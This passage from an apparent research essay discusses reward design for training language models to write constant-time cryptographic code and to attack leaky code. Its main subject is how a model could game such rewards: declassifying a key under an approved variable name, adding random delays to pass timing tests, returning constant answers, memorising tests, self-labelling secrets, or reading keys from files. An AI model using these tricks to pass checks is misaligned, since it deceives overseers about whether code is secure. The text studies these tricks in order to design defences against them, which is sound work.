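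Declassification is harder to police because some programs need it, as NaCl's decryption function does for its early return. If the model can declassify any value, it can declassify the key. The task can list the permitted releases, but it must identify values by where they leave the routine, not by name. CT-LLVM lets users specify declassified variables by name and type, so a model could copy the key into a variable with an approved name. Alternatively, the check can compare only runs with the same public output, as ct-verif does for branches the programmer has marked as benign. Declassifying the key then achieves nothing, as long as the model can't choose which outputs are public. If nobody knows in advance what a program should release, a person has to review the model's choices.

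A model can also game a timing test by adding random delays. In the earlier PIN check example, a difference of 8 cycles in noise of 200 cycles gave a t-statistic of 5.7 after 40,000 measurements per class. If the model adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 2,000 cycles, the t-statistic falls to about 0.6 and the program passes. An attacker can still exploit the leak with about a hundred times as many measurements. Comparing logs avoids this problem because the checking software can give both runs the same random numbers, which makes the delays identical. It would be better to leave timing tests out of the reward and use them afterwards to look for leaks that the leakage model omits.

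Finally, a routine can pass the timing check without using its secret. A PIN check that always returns false is constant-time and gives the right answer for nearly all random guesses. It would have a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. The functional tests must therefore include correct PINs and, more generally, pairs of secrets for which the right answers differ, so that a routine can't pass without using the secret. If training repeats the same tests thousands of times, the model may memorise them, so the software should draw new ones. Le and colleagues give a similar warning about their own experiments, which reused a fixed set of probes throughout training.

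Training rewards a model only for eliminating leaks that the leakage model covers. If the leakage model omitted division, for instance, code like the original Kyber implementation would receive the full reward. This problem has no complete remedy, because a stricter leakage model helps with known leaks but can't cover future discoveries like GoFetch.

### Labels for ordinary software

In cryptography, people mostly agree on what is secret. A standard defines which inputs are private keys, and the constant-time rules provide a leakage model. Even so, the labels for the second KyberSlash leak were wrong at first. There may also be too few labelled routines for training. Tan considered 919 training tasks few for this kind of learning, while Cai and colleagues tested 87 implementations and s2n-bignum has 615 routines.

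Treating every argument as secret, as CT-LLVM does, would provide many more tasks without labelling. But it would also penalize a routine for looping over a message of public length. Treating lengths as public would remove many of these false alarms, though lengths are sometimes secret.

Ordinary software has no such conventions. In an online shop, a customer's address is secret from other customers but not from the delivery company, and developers rarely record this in machine-readable form. If the model being trained supplied the labels, it could influence its own reward, and nobody seems to have measured how well models label secrets.

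The leakage model is a bigger difficulty. If an online shop followed the constant-time rules for all private data, it couldn't use an ordinary database index, because an index finds a customer's record quickly by using the records' contents to decide where to look. Most shops would accept a small timing leak to keep their website usable.

A more practical reward would ignore timing and compare only what each user sees. The software could run the shop twice with different private data for Alice and check that Bob's pages are the same. If the shop has an access-control policy, it already lists which data Bob may not see, so it could provide most of the labels. There would still be exceptions. For example, if Alice buys the last item, Bob's page may show that it has sold out. Someone would have to approve each exception as a declassification.

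### Rewards for attacks

A reward for breaking such code is much simpler. The scoring software generates a secret key, lets the model attack a program that uses it, and compares the model's answer with the key. A lucky guess is practically impossible for a 128-bit key, so a single match shows that the attack worked. The software doesn't need a leakage model because the comparison is the same whether the attack used the cache, variable-time division or a previously unknown channel.

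FALCON already relies on this kind of confirmation. A probe plants a distinctive string in data the program shouldn't reveal, and a detector fires if the string appears in the output. More attempts also help the attacker. GPT-5.4 produced an attack that FALCON accepted for 20% of the tasks in one benchmark with one probe per task, and for 40% with 10 to 20 probes. Someone training a model to defend has no equally simple test, since a failed attack doesn't show that the code is secure.

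A model might also game an attack reward by reading the key from a file instead of recovering it from the program's behaviour. FALCON discards probes that print the planted string themselves or replace the code they are meant to attack, and its checks for such problems rejected 11% of 24,515 probes. With an attack reward, the key must therefore be well isolated, but nobody has to decide what counts as a leak.

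Attacks can also take a long time to score. The faster of the two KyberSlash attacks took about four minutes on a real chip, so a million runs would take about 67,000 hours. Rewards would also be rare at first, because a nearly complete key gets no reward. For the PIN check, the software could give credit for each correct digit, which suits an attack that finds the digits one at a time. A simulator that reports branches and addresses exactly would save most of the measuring time.

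Training a model to write constant-time code and training one to break code that isn't constant-time both require routines with known secrets, a way to run them repeatedly and a record of what an observer sees. Publishing an environment for defensive training therefore also provides most of what is needed for attack training.
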